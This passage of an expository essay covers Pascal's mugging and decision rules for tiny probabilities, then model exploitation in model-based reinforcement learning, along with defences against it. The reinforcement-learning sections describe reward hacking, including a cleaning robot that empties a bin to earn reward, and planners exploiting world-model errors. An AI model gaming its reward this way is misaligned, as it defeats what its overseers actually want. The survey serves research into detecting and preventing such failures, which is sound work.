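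Yudkowsky chose such a number to defeat a standard simplicity rule, which gives a hypothesis that takes K bits to describe a starting probability of about 2^−K. Under this rule, twenty extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less probable. It takes about 332 bits to offset a claim about 10^100 lives, and a full description of a magical being might well take that many. Offsetting a claim about 10^(10^100) lives would take more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe, yet a short program can specify the number. The stakes can therefore grow much faster than the simplicity rule reduces the probability.

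Bostrom's version doesn't raise this difficulty. In his 2013 follow-up, *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky says he would give a random stranger less than one chance in 10^18 of having such powers, which is enough to reject an offer of 10^18 happy days. To refuse 3↑↑↑↑3 lives on the same ground, an agent needs a probability too small for ordinary reasoning about strangers to produce.

The problem remains even without a mugger. An agent with unlimited utility has to add up probability times utility over every hypothesis it can describe, and under the simplicity rule the terms keep growing, so the sum has no finite value. A commenter in *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* gives the example of a god who punishes theft from cookie jars with eternal torture. The existence of religions is weak evidence for such a god, and some hypothesis of this kind would dominate the agent's decisions. *Evaluating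 the Infinite* (2025) describes a way to compare infinite expectations, but under that method any chance of an infinite expectation still outranks every finite prize.

Yudkowsky mainly worried that a machine without a built-in check would give in to the mugger, whereas most people would laugh without knowing which rule justifies their refusal.

### What the world model can still object to

A feasibility check rejects both promises on any model based on known physics. 10^18 days is about 200,000 times the present age of the universe. A computer made from all of the roughly 10^80 atoms within range of telescopes could not simulate 3↑↑↑↑3 people. But the mugger says his powers come from outside that physics, so the check establishes only an upper limit:

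P(promise is true) ≤ P(the world model is wrong in the way the promise requires)

The consistency check cannot determine the number on the right. Unless that number is exactly zero, a mugger can outweigh it by promising a large enough prize to an agent with unlimited utility.

The agent can still question what its money would achieve. The mugger's offer combines the claim that such payoffs are possible at all with the claim that paying him makes one likelier than any other use of the money. If V is the value of the payoff, what matters is the difference:

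Advantage of paying = V × [P(V | pay him) − P(V | best other use)]

The price doesn't affect the comparison because the agent spends the money either way. Suppose Pascal thinks the mugger has a 10^−16 chance of keeping his promise, but that saving the money for a more convincing magician would give a chance of 2 × 10^−16. If V is 10^18, paying the mugger is 100 units worse than waiting. No realistic evidence could rule out magic altogether, but there is plenty of evidence that a man who has just attempted a robbery is unlikely to provide it.

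This answer lets the agent refuse one mugger, but the agent still has to look for the better magician. It also cannot assume that all outlandish possibilities cancel out. Yudkowsky points out that the chance of a mugger saving people and the chance of his killing them would have to match to an absurd number of decimal places, and any remaining difference would determine the agent's choice. Hiller and Hasan defend a weaker form of cancellation, which they call "many muggers". They argue that an agent may discount a tiny chance of a great reward that happens to catch its attention if there are many similar rewards it might receive by choosing otherwise.

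*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) offers a practical rule for decisions about small risks of catastrophe. Before acting on a tiny probability of an enormous impact, people should be confident of a lower bound on the probability and an upper bound on the impact. They should also look for other hypotheses whose probability times impact is at least as high. Pascal meets none of these conditions, since his probability of 10^−16 is only a guess and the mugger chooses the size of the impact.

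### How fast belief has to fall

How much should the agent's belief fall as the promise grows? Let c be the chance that a promise of one unit of utility is true, and suppose that the chance of a true payoff above v falls as a power of v:

P(true payoff above v) = c × v^(−a)

If the agent uses this as its probability that a promise of v is true, its expected gain, before it subtracts the price, is

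G(v) = v × c × v^(−a) = c × v^(1−a)

The exponent a measures how fast belief falls. If a is below 1, larger promises bring larger expected gains. If a is exactly 1, the expected gain is the same for every promise, and if a is above 1, it shrinks as the promise grows. In the table, c is one in a thousand and the wallet is worth 1 unit.

| Promised happy days | Gain if a = 1/2 | Gain if a = 1 | Gain if a = 2 |
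|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.001 | 10^−9 |
| 10^18 | 1 million | 0.001 | 10^−21 |

An exponent of 1/2 gives the promise of 10^18 days a probability of 10^−12, so the expected gain is still a million days. An agent with this exponent hands over its wallet for any promise above a million days. With an exponent of 1, the probability is 10^−21 and the expected gain is 0.001 days, as it is for every other promise, so no promise is large enough. With an exponent of 2, the probability is 10^−39, and bigger promises lower the expected gain.

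For promises of money, the agent can get a rough exponent from its world model, in which the number of people with fortunes above v falls roughly as v^(−1.5). A liar can name a large sum as easily as a small one, so doubling the promised sum cuts the expected gain by about 30 per cent. Pascal was therefore right to trust the offer of 20,000 livres less than the smaller ones. Nobody has similar data on how much happiness or how many lives a magician can provide, so for those promises the agent needs another argument for its exponent.

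In Hiller and Hasan's version of Pascal's mugging, Pascal puts the chance of receiving x promised days of bliss at 1/(10^6 × (x + 1,000)), so no single promise is worth even a millionth of a day to him. The mugger then introduces his Boss, who says that whenever he promises x days, 2^x colleagues silently promise the same. Pascal had assumed that a promise of x days would be made with probability 1/2^x. The colleagues exactly cancel this factor, so his expected gain becomes infinite, even if he allows only one chance in 1,000 quadrillion that they are serious. He can make the expected gain finite again by replacing x with 2^x in his formula for the chance of receiving the days, but he admits that his only reason for doing so is to keep his wallet.

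### Hanson's leverage penalty

Robin Hanson's proposal to cut the probability of such claims in proportion to the number of people affected provides a reason for an exponent of 1. He suggested it in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post, and *Pascal's Muggle* sets out the reasoning:

1. If an agent can settle the fate of N people, it holds a position on which all those people depend.
2. Few can hold such a position. Yudkowsky allows at most ten people who share responsibility for any one outcome, and at most ten decisive occasions in anybody's life.
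3. Before it looks at any evidence, an agent should regard itself as a random member of the whole population.
4. The chance that it holds such a position is therefore at most 100/N.

Multiplying by N leaves at most 100 lives at stake, however many the mugger mentions. He therefore gains nothing by naming a larger number, but 100 lives for five dollars would still be an excellent bargain. To refuse, the agent also needs ordinary doubts about the mugger's honesty. The argument concerns other people's lives, whereas Bostrom's Pascal would receive all the happy days himself. Yudkowsky notes that the same reasoning works for any events connected by cause and effect, so an agent could also apply it to days.

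*Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* objects that the penalty makes it almost unbelievable that people alive today could do anything about global warming, since trillions of future people may depend on what they do. It also objects that everybody in an infinite universe could be in a position to affect N people, which contradicts the second premise.

### The agent that no evidence could convince

Yudkowsky himself objects that the penalty may be too strong. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger offers to save 10^(10^100) lives for five dollars and the agent refuses. The mugger then tears open the sky, and people in the next street start screaming. The agent still refuses, because it would need about 10^100 bits of evidence to overcome its prior, more than any brain can receive. Later, a colleague discovers simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the observations. The equations also imply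 that humanity's descendants could create 10^(10^100) people, so the agent rejects them too.

The objection is weaker for numbers that fit into the known universe. Suppose that 10^80 centuries of future life depend on the hundred billion humans who have lived so far. The penalty puts the probability that an agent is one of those humans at about one in 10^68, which takes 226 bits of evidence to overcome. Human eyes deliver about a megabit a second, so anyone who looks around a room on Earth can become convinced that they are there. The same calculation answers the global warming objection, because stakes of trillions of people require even fewer bits.

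No experience could provide enough evidence to make a promise to save 3↑↑↑3 lives probable, but the agent can still treat the hole in the sky as evidence. Suppose the hole is a billion times likelier if the mugger is telling the truth. If the mugger promises to save N lives, the probability that he can do so rises from 1/N to 10^9/N, and multiplying by N gives an expected billion lives saved. The agent pays the five dollars because of this evidence, and would be equally willing to pay if the mugger had named a larger number. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends priors that penalise huge payoffs, but also accepts that they still allow some long-shot gambles.

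Yudkowsky finds this answer suspicious, because the agent hands over its money while still almost certain that paying will do no good. He would prefer an agent that reconsidered its prior after seeing the sky open, since an agent with a good prior should almost never see strong evidence for something it had considered so improbable. The agent would have to see the evidence, because if imagining it were enough, the mugger could collect the money just by describing the hole in the sky. Yudkowsky could not say exactly how the agent should reconsider its prior, and he called the problem wide open.

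### One promise divided into many

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* also favours an exponent of 1, for a different reason. Suppose the mugger asks for a penny 2,000 times instead of $20 once, and splits the promised reward to match. If belief falls faster than the promise grows, the agent may accept all the small deals and reject the large one, although the totals are identical. According to the essay, an agent whose belief falls exactly in proportion to the promise's growth treats both alike.

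That claim is wrong. With an exponent of 1, the expected gain from a promise doesn't depend on the promise's size. If that gain is $1, the agent will refuse to pay $20 for a promise but will pay a penny, and after 2,000 such deals it will have spent the same $20. Yudkowsky gives a similar example in which an agent declines to pay five dollars for 3↑↑↑3 lives but pays a penny for a five-hundredth as many.

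The agent can avoid the inconsistency by treating the series as one promise. All 2,000 promises depend on whether the mugger has magical powers, so either all of them are good or none are. The agent should therefore apply its formula once, to the total reward, so that the result is the same however the mugger divides the deal. This works for any exponent, so it gives no reason to prefer an exponent of 1.

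An exponent of exactly 1 also makes the expected number of lives at stake infinite. If an agent assigns a probability of 1/N to N lives being at stake, for every N, then each N adds one life to the expected total, and the sum over all N is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the simplicity rule, so that probability falls somewhat faster than the stakes rise and the sum should become finite.

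### Estimates with large errors

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, derived a falling curve from statistics. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) starts with a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars and another that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The beer website BeerAdvocate handles such cases by adding ten imaginary reviews to every product, each with the average rating, which was 3.66 stars at the time. Under that rule, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

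Karnofsky applies the same idea to the value of actions. Suppose that experience gives the agent a bell curve for how much good an action does, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody estimates the value of an action at X, but so roughly that the error has a standard deviation of X as well. Bayes's rule weights the prior mean and the estimate by one over their variances:

Adjusted value = (0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (X² + 1)

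A claim of 1 is adjusted to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001. For large claims, the adjusted value falls as 1/X, as it does in the earlier formula with an exponent of 2.

Much of this result comes from the assumptions. Under a bell curve, the chance that an action is worth 40 standard deviations is below one in 10^349, yet the inventors of some vaccines may well have done that much good. The result also requires the error to grow with the claim. Suppose instead that the natural logarithm of an action's value follows the bell curve, and that estimates of the logarithm have an error of 3 whatever the size of the claim. The median adjusted estimate for a claim of X is then X^0.1, which is 10 for a claim of 10^10 and 63 for a claim of 10^18. The mugger therefore gains by promising more, though slowly.

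In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) lets Pascal correct for his mistakes about probabilities. The right probability is 10^−16 for half the muggers he expects to meet and 10^−20 for the other half, but he can't tell them apart and guesses at random. Each mugger offers a reward that is worth 1.5 units according to Pascal's guess. Because the guess is random, he should value the offer using the average probability, about 5 × 10^−17, whatever he guesses. If he guesses 10^−16, the reward is 1.5 × 10^16 days and the offer is worth 0.75 units, so he should refuse. If he guesses 10^−20, the reward is 1.5 × 10^20 days and the offer is worth about 7,500 units.

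Pascal's best plan is therefore to refuse muggers who seem more honest and pay those who seem less honest, which even he finds bizarre. The plan doesn't protect him from extreme promises either, because the correction divides the expected gain by a finite factor and the mugger can multiply his promise by a larger one. Karnofsky's adjustment avoids this problem only because its error grows with the promise.

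### A ceiling on utility

An upper limit on utility lets Pascal refuse the mugger without assigning any special probabilities. If nothing can be worth more than 20 billion units to Pascal, a 10^−16 chance of any payoff is worth at most 0.000002 units, and he keeps his wallet. To get the wallet, the mugger would have to convince him that the chance is above one in 20 billion.

Independent arguments also support a ceiling on utility. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises an argument by Robert Aumann that an agent without a ceiling would give up a long and happy life for a lottery with an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently good prize and a bad outcome otherwise. Savage's postulates also imply a bounded utility function, so Bostrom's Pascal, who describes his utility function as unbounded, violates at least one of them.

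*Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* objects that an immortal agent would enjoy itself for a million years, reach its utility limit and then starve because nothing mattered any more. This objection applies only to an agent that can reach its limit. If x happy years have a utility of x/(x + 100), for example, every extra year adds utility but the total never reaches 1. The essay's other question, how to choose the limit, is harder. If the limit is too high, the mugger can still succeed, and if it is too low, the agent stops caring about things that matter.

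A ceiling is also easier to accept for happy days than for lives. A person's billionth year of happiness may add little to that person's good, but the billionth person saved from drowning has as much to lose as the first. *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* makes this distinction, treating bounded utility as at least slightly plausible for an individual's own good but not at all plausible for moral value. A ceiling may therefore be a reasonable answer to Bostrom's mugger but a poor one to Yudkowsky's.

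### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Refusing every bet on a tiny probability also has a drawback. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates it with a story. A dying man has a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 trades, the man has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and he dies that night.

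Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices must have one of three unattractive features:

- Reckless theories recommend giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently large.
- Timid theories sometimes permit turning down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- Non-transitive theories allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

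An agent that maximises expected value is timid if its utility has an upper limit. If the dying man's utility for x years of life is x/(x + 100), he makes five trades and stops with a 99.5 per cent chance of 100,000 years. The sixth ticket offers a million years at almost the same odds, but taking it would lower his expected utility from 0.9940 to 0.9939. Refusing it seems overcautious, though much less disastrous than making all 50,000 trades.

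*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that recklessness, which Wilkinson calls fanaticism, is less bad than the alternatives. One of his objections to these is that they make choices depend on remote events, even those in ancient Egypt. Suppose that utility is a bounded function of all the happy lives in history. If archaeologists found that the ancient Egyptians were more numerous and happier than anyone thought, total utility would be closer to its upper bound. That could change which rescue plan is best today, even though no plan could affect the Egyptians.

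An agent may also be unsure which theory is right. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if it handles this uncertainty by maximizing expected utility, even the slightest belief in a reckless theory makes the agent reckless. An agent that adopts a ceiling but slightly doubts it could therefore hand over its wallet because of that doubt.

*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes replacing expected utility with stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. If Pascal keeps his wallet, he is certain to get 1 unit, and if he pays, he has a 10^−16 chance of getting far more. Neither option dominates, so he may do either. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) goes further and recommends setting formal decision theory aside when it gives bad results, as people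 have done for most of history. A person can do this, but anyone building an automatic agent must still decide what it should do instead.

### Unlikely events and unlikely worlds

A probability threshold that rejects honest lottery tickets would also give engineers no reason to worry about buildings collapsing. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* puts the rate of collapse at perhaps one per million years of building use, and the rate is that low because engineers worry about it.

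In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek proposes that agents may ignore outcomes that occur only in models of the world they barely believe. He compares two requests for pocket change. In return for the money, a shifty man promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic, while a warlord promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days' time. The chance of either good outcome is tiny, and Kaczmarek stipulates that the expected values are equal. He would still ignore the shifty man and pay the warlord, because snow in Los Angeles would be a rare event in the world as he understands it, whereas working magic would force him to discard that understanding.

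A consistency check can separate promises that need good luck from promises that need different laws of nature, without affecting the engineers' concerns. It also limits the mugger, who has to claim something fantastic once he promises more than anyone could deliver in the ordinary world. As Kaczmarek admits, it doesn't show that the warlord is honest.

The check cannot determine how much belief the alternative models deserve, or when that belief is small enough to ignore. Kaczmarek first tried to measure how far an outcome departs from the agent's model, averaged over the models the agent finds plausible. In his example, an agent splits 98 per cent of its belief between two rival theories and gives a third 2 per cent. The two main theories contradict each other so sharply that the agent may ignore the outcomes they favour and treat the 2 per cent outcome as certain. He therefore added the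 condition that the agent must barely believe the models in question.

But "barely" is a threshold, and whether a possibility meets it depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Pascal's mugging notes that an existential risk of 1 in 100 per century is also a risk of about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. Models can be divided in the same way. An agent that gives a one per cent chance to "physics is wrong about something important" could list a billion different ways for physics to be wrong, each with a negligible probability. Kaczmarek's principle requires their combined probability to be tiny as well, so this agent can't dismiss them all. It still has to decide which of these errors would let the mugger save a quadrillion lives.

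## Planners that find impossible rewards in their own world models

A feasibility check compares a payoff claim with the agent's world model. This works better for a stranger's claim, such as the mugger's promise to Pascal, than for a claim that a planner finds by searching its own world model. The planner's claims come from that model, so they agree with it even where it is wrong.

Suppose an agent's learned model of a maze has an opening where the real maze has a wall. The route through the opening would take three steps and the route around takes seven, so the planner picks the shorter one and the agent walks into the wall. Researchers call it model exploitation when a planner chooses actions that look good only because its world model is wrong. This differs from tampering with the reward signal, because the agent expects to reach the goal.

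### How a model-based agent plans

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring. A state here is the agent's situation at one step, such as its square in the maze, and a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A model-based agent learns to predict its environment and plans with the predictions:

1. It acts and records transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state.
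2. It trains a world model to predict the reward and the next state from the current state and the action.
3. From its current state, it runs many sequences of actions through the model.
4. It scores each sequence by adding up the predicted rewards, with later rewards counting for less, plus an estimate of what the last imagined state is worth.
5. It performs the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again.

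The standard planner that Spieler and Behnke (2026) replace in *Dream-MPC* makes 9,216 predictions for every action the agent performs, because it considers 512 sequences of three actions and refines them six times (512 × 6 × 3). Their planner starts with five sequences that a trained policy suggests and improves each one by following the slope of its predicted return, so it needs only 15 predictions.

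Other agents train a policy on imagined experience and then act without planning. This training is still a search, but over policies instead of action sequences, and it can also find impossible rewards in the world model.

### Why the search favours errors

Some inflated predictions are due to chance. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent can go right and receive nothing, or go left to a state with many actions whose rewards vary around an average of −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. Going right is better. Suppose the agent has tried each action on the left once and uses the result as its estimate. The highest of 10 such estimates averages about 1.4, the highest of 100 about 2.4, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.1. No single estimate is biased, but the highest one is, because it probably owes its position to luck. This is the optimizer's curse:

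E[max X] ≥ max E[X]

More data would shrink these errors, but some errors come from gaps in the data. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for self-driving cars. Recordings of competent drivers contain little late braking, so a model trained on them predicts its consequences unreliably. Some predictions will be too pessimistic and others too optimistic. The planner chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to choose one whose prediction is too optimistic.

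An agent that acts on an inflated prediction usually discovers the mistake, but an agent driving a car may crash in the process. An agent that learns offline, from a fixed set of recordings, cannot discover the mistake during training.

### Models that reverse the ranking of two policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation by the order in which models rank policies. A transition model T gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Let J_T(π) be the expected total reward of policy π if the world follows T. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that

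J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

If T is the real world and T′ is the agent's model, the agent prefers a policy that is worse in reality. In the maze, suppose the goal is worth 1 and loses 10 per cent of its value with each step. The route around the wall takes seven steps, so it is worth 0.9^7, or about 0.48, both in reality and in the model. The route through it takes three steps in the model, where it is worth 0.9^3, or about 0.73, but it is worth nothing in reality.

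A model is exploitable when its errors change the order in which it ranks policies. Tiny errors can do this if two policies are nearly tied, but a model that doubles the value of every policy is not exploitable, even though it is badly wrong, because the order stays the same.

The definition follows one that Joar Skalse and colleagues gave for reward hacking in 2022. In theirs, the world stays fixed and the reward function changes. Reward functions R and R′ are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

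J_R(π) > J_R(π′) and J_R′(π′) > J_R′(π)

Suppose an office wants clean floors but rewards its cleaning robot for each piece of rubbish it puts in the bin. A robot that keeps emptying the bin onto the floor and refilling it earns more reward than one that cleans the room once, even though it does a worse job of keeping the floors clean.

### The theorem

The main theorem of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* covers any policy set that contains an open subset, meaning that the set includes some policy and every policy sufficiently close to it. For an agent that can turn left or right, one example is the set of all policies that turn left with a probability between 40 and 60 per cent in each state. On any such set, every non-trivial, non-equivalent pair of transition models is exploitable. A model is trivial if it gives all policies the same value, and two models are equivalent if they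 rank all policies in the same order, including ties.

The theorem shows that, on large policy sets, if two models rank policies differently at all, they rank at least one pair in opposite orders. On these sets, the models can't differ only over ties, where one model gives two policies equal value and the other ranks one above the other.

The proof compares the small changes to a policy that raise its value under each model. A policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so the proof can extend a pattern from a small region to the whole space. If the same direction of change is best under both models throughout the open subset, the models therefore rank all policies alike. Otherwise, the best directions differ at some policy. Suppose raising one action's probability by a percentage point adds 1 to the value in both reality and the model, while raising another's adds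 1 only in the model. If the agent lowers the first probability by one point and raises the second by two, the predicted value rises by 1 and the real value falls by 1.

Restricting the agent to good policies does not prevent this. The set of all policies that fall short of the best by less than some fixed amount, however small, also contains an open subset. So does the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

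Limiting the agent to a short list of policies helps with reward functions. Skalse and colleagues showed that for almost any finite list, there is an imperfect reward function that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true one and still cannot be hacked. No such guarantee exists for transition models. In a counterexample with two states and three policies, one policy earns the full reward in both states, another earns it in only one, and the third never earns it. Every possible transition model ranks them in that order, so all the models are equivalent. No modelling error could mislead the agent there, but the example shows that shortening the list is not a general way to find safe imperfect models.

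### Exploitation as a kind of reward hacking

A false belief about the world can always be redescribed as a false reward. Each policy has a count of how often it takes each action in each state of the real world, with later steps given less weight. Subtracting the better policy's counts from the worse policy's counts gives a new reward, R′. In the maze, R′ is positive for walking into the wall and negative for going round it. Going round scores higher under the true reward and walking into the wall scores higher under R′, so the two rewards are hackable. As in the dollar-yen example, someone who watched only the agent's choice of route could not tell whether the agent was wrong about the wall or liked walking into it.

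The reverse construction, which replaces a faulty reward function with a faulty transition model, can fail. Suppose that pressing the left button pays $1 in every state, and a faulty reward function pays for the right button instead. This pair of reward functions is hackable. But the payment never depends on which state the agent reaches, so a given policy has the same value under every transition model, and no error about where the buttons lead could make the agent choose the wrong one.

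The theorem applies only to finite numbers of states and actions, but a robot's position varies continuously. It also does not distinguish a reversal worth a millionth of a point from one that wrecks a car, and it does not show that a planner will find either.

### How far ahead an agent can safely plan

The second half of the theory ignores small reversals. Two models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and each model sees a gap of more than ε. Suppose each step pays between 0 and 1, and each step's delay multiplies a reward by γ. The effective horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ) steps, and h is also the largest total the agent can earn. Let δ be the model error, meaning the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states for any state and action. A policy's predicted value then differs from its real value by at most

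B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

Reversing a ranking by more than ε on both sides takes errors that add up to more than 2ε across the two policies. Each policy contributes at most B, so no such reversal exists as long as B is no larger than ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon:

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With a model error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. With an error of 0.0001, it is (2 + √40,000)/2 = 101 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore extends the safe horizon only about ninefold.

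This is partly because a fixed tolerance becomes stricter as the possible total grows. A gap of 1 is 9 per cent of the largest possible total at 11 steps but 1 per cent at 101. If the tolerance is always 10 per cent of the largest possible total, the same bound gives a horizon of 1 + 1/(9δ).

| Model error δ | Safe horizon if the tolerance is 1 | Safe horizon if the tolerance is 10% of the largest total |
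|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 steps | 1.2 steps |
| 0.1 | 4.2 steps | 2.1 steps |
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 12 steps |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 1,112 steps |

The formula is exact for the worst case. For example, a machine might give a reward of 1 per step and have two buttons, one safe and the other with a 1 per cent chance of breaking the machine for good at each press. The agent's model swaps the two buttons. At a horizon of 11 steps, always pressing the safe button is worth 11 and always pressing the other is worth 10. At a horizon of 101 steps, the values are 101 and 50.5, so the same 1 per cent error loses the agent half the reward it could have had.

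Most models do better than the worst case. For two exploitable pairs in the paper, with errors of 0.81 and 0.64 and a horizon of 10 steps, the formula allows reversals of up to 8.8 and 8.5. The largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35.

A bigger practical problem is that δ depends on the single worst prediction. Suppose a model of a maze is right about every move except one, where it puts most of its probability on the wrong square. Then δ is at least 0.5, and with a tolerance of 1 the guarantee covers at most 2.4 steps.

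### Towers that fell only in the model

A planner may never reach the worst prediction, so the size of the errors in the states a trained agent visits also matters. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, measured these errors in a computer game in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers. The world model tracked 206 units, and the policy trained entirely inside it, in imagined games of 1,400 time steps. The reward function included terms for damaging and destroying towers.

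An early version of the world model predicted about the right number of tower falls in the games it had learned from. In the final policy's games, it predicted 1.79 times the actual number, and only 29 per cent of the predicted falls matched real ones. Its predictions of hero and tower health were worse after 200 steps than a forecast of no change. After training on the policy's recent games, the model predicted 1.16 times the actual number of falls.

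Kieto also tested the effect of this repair. Policies that continued training in the early model won 49.0 per cent of real games, compared with 58.2 per cent for those that continued in the repaired model. The full system, which kept updating the model and held the policy close to the best version found so far in real games, won 70.2 per cent.

Without that restraint, the policy repeatedly collapsed, going from about 30 wins in 60 real games to between zero and eight after four to six more updates. The imagined reward gave almost no warning, with a correlation of only 0.23 with real wins. The policy was learning to avoid fights, because the model overestimated the reward for safe activities and the reward function penalized deaths. The number of kills in real games tracked the collapse far better, with a correlation of 0.84.

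The model also left out some real sources of reward, and a search within the model cannot find those. It produced almost no stuns, which briefly disable an opponent, and the policy used one before only 7 per cent of its kills, compared with 26 per cent for the game's standard computer player.

The evidence comes from one game and one opponent, and the main training runs were not repeated. All the wins were on the side of the map that the standard player always wins when it plays itself. The 1.79 figure compares events that earn reward, not total returns, so it does not measure how much the policy's total predicted payoff was inflated.

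### What the usual defences check

A planner's claims always agree with the world model behind them, so a defence against impossible rewards has to use other information. One common source is a group of models trained on the same data from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to agree where the data contain many examples and differ where there are few, so disagreement shows how well the data determine a prediction. However, the models can share errors and agree on a false prediction, such as a hole in a solid wall.

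Spieler and Behnke turn disagreement into a penalty. Their planner has several estimates of what a state is worth, and it computes

u = mean of the estimates × standard deviation of the estimates

It then subtracts 0.01 × u from the score of the sequence. If three estimates are 90, 100 and 110, the mean is 100, the standard deviation is 10 and the penalty is 10. If they are 20, 100 and 180, the mean is the same but the penalty is 80. As written, the formula suits only tasks with positive values, because a negative mean makes u negative, and subtracting it rewards the planner for uncertainty.

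MOPO (2020) likewise subtracts a penalty for disagreement between models from the predicted return. In MOReL, from the same year, the imagined agent enters a pessimistic absorbing state, which it can never leave, once the models' disagreement exceeds a threshold. The planner then avoids regions where the models disagree that much, as if they were dangerous. COMBO (2021) lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions without measuring uncertainty directly.

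All of these methods can reject real opportunities. Qu and colleagues note that a planner confined to familiar actions can hardly drive better than the human drivers in its data. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls the choice of threshold an open question. If the threshold is too strict, the agent loses imagined experience it could have learned from, and if it is too loose, the agent trains on states where the model's predictions are unreliable.

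Short imagined rollouts limit how far errors can accumulate, but they don't check any particular prediction. If each step has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, a 20-step rollout has an 82 per cent chance of being right throughout, and a 1,400-step rollout has less than a one in a million chance. Many agents that learn in imagination use rollouts of 15 to 20 steps for this reason. But a short rollout cannot include rewards that arrive after it ends, so the agent adds an estimate of the last state's value, and that estimate can also be too high.

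### Learning which goals are impossible

Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, built a feasibility check for planners that first imagine a target state and then look for a way to reach it. In their test game, an agent crosses a field of lava to find a sword and a shield and then fights a monster. Some imagined targets can never occur, such as a view of the field with no agent in it. Others are possible in general but not from the agent's current state. For example, the agent cannot drop the sword, so once it has the sword, it cannot reach any target state without it.

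The evaluator estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach a target. After each real step, it updates this estimate to one more than the next state's estimate. If the episode ends before the agent reaches the target, the remaining steps count as infinite. The estimate for an impossible target therefore keeps growing, and the agent can reject the target once the estimate is high enough.

An evaluator trained only on targets the agent has reached may accept impossible ones, so Zhao and colleagues also train it on targets the planner has imagined. They report large reductions in plans based on impossible targets. They also warn that an agent may turn to a riskier target if it wrongly rejects a safe one.

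Qu and colleagues fill the gaps in the data instead. They let poorly trained drivers crash in simulation while an expert program records what each driver should have done. The world model can then learn the consequences of late braking before the planner crashes. On a standard set of simulated routes, their system completed 95 per cent of the distance on average, more than any system they compared it with. The system had a bird's-eye view of the road that a real car would lack.

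### Asking people which prediction looks real

People can often recognise an impossible event even if they cannot demonstrate the right behaviour. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes using this ability to repair world models. A person compares two imagined moves and chooses the more realistic one. The wording of the question matters because someone asked which maze route is better may choose the shortcut through the wall, which would reinforce the model's error.

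The method treats the model's own probabilities as a prediction of the person's choice. If the model gives moves A and B the probabilities p(A) and p(B), then

P(person prefers A) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.3 to stopping at the wall and 0.6 to passing through it. This implies only a one-in-three chance that a person will find stopping more realistic. If the person chooses stopping, training raises its probability relative to that of passing through. To avoid wasting questions on moves that the model already predicts well, RENEW mostly draws its questions from states where the predictions of three models differ.

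The main experiment used mazes of four sizes. Each model first learned from 500 recorded moves and then received 1,600 preference labels. The table compares RENEW with a version that queries random states, and shows the percentage of moves each model predicted correctly.

| Maze | Before repair | Random questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
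| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

For the two larger mazes, the confidence intervals of RENEW and random questioning overlap. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, RENEW improved the original model and random questioning made it worse. But in two simple physics tasks with continuous motion, random questioning did better than RENEW in one of the two settings the researchers tried.

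The labels in these experiments came from a program that knew the true rules of each game, not from people, who would have made mistakes and hesitated. Preferences also carry little information. A model trained on them from scratch needed about a million labels to match what it could learn from 1,000 recorded moves. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the models' errors and uncertainty, but not how much reward a planner earned with them. A model with 97.2 per cent accuracy still gets some moves in the maze wrong, and one such error may be enough to lead a planner to an impossible reward.

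### Values that no single policy can achieve

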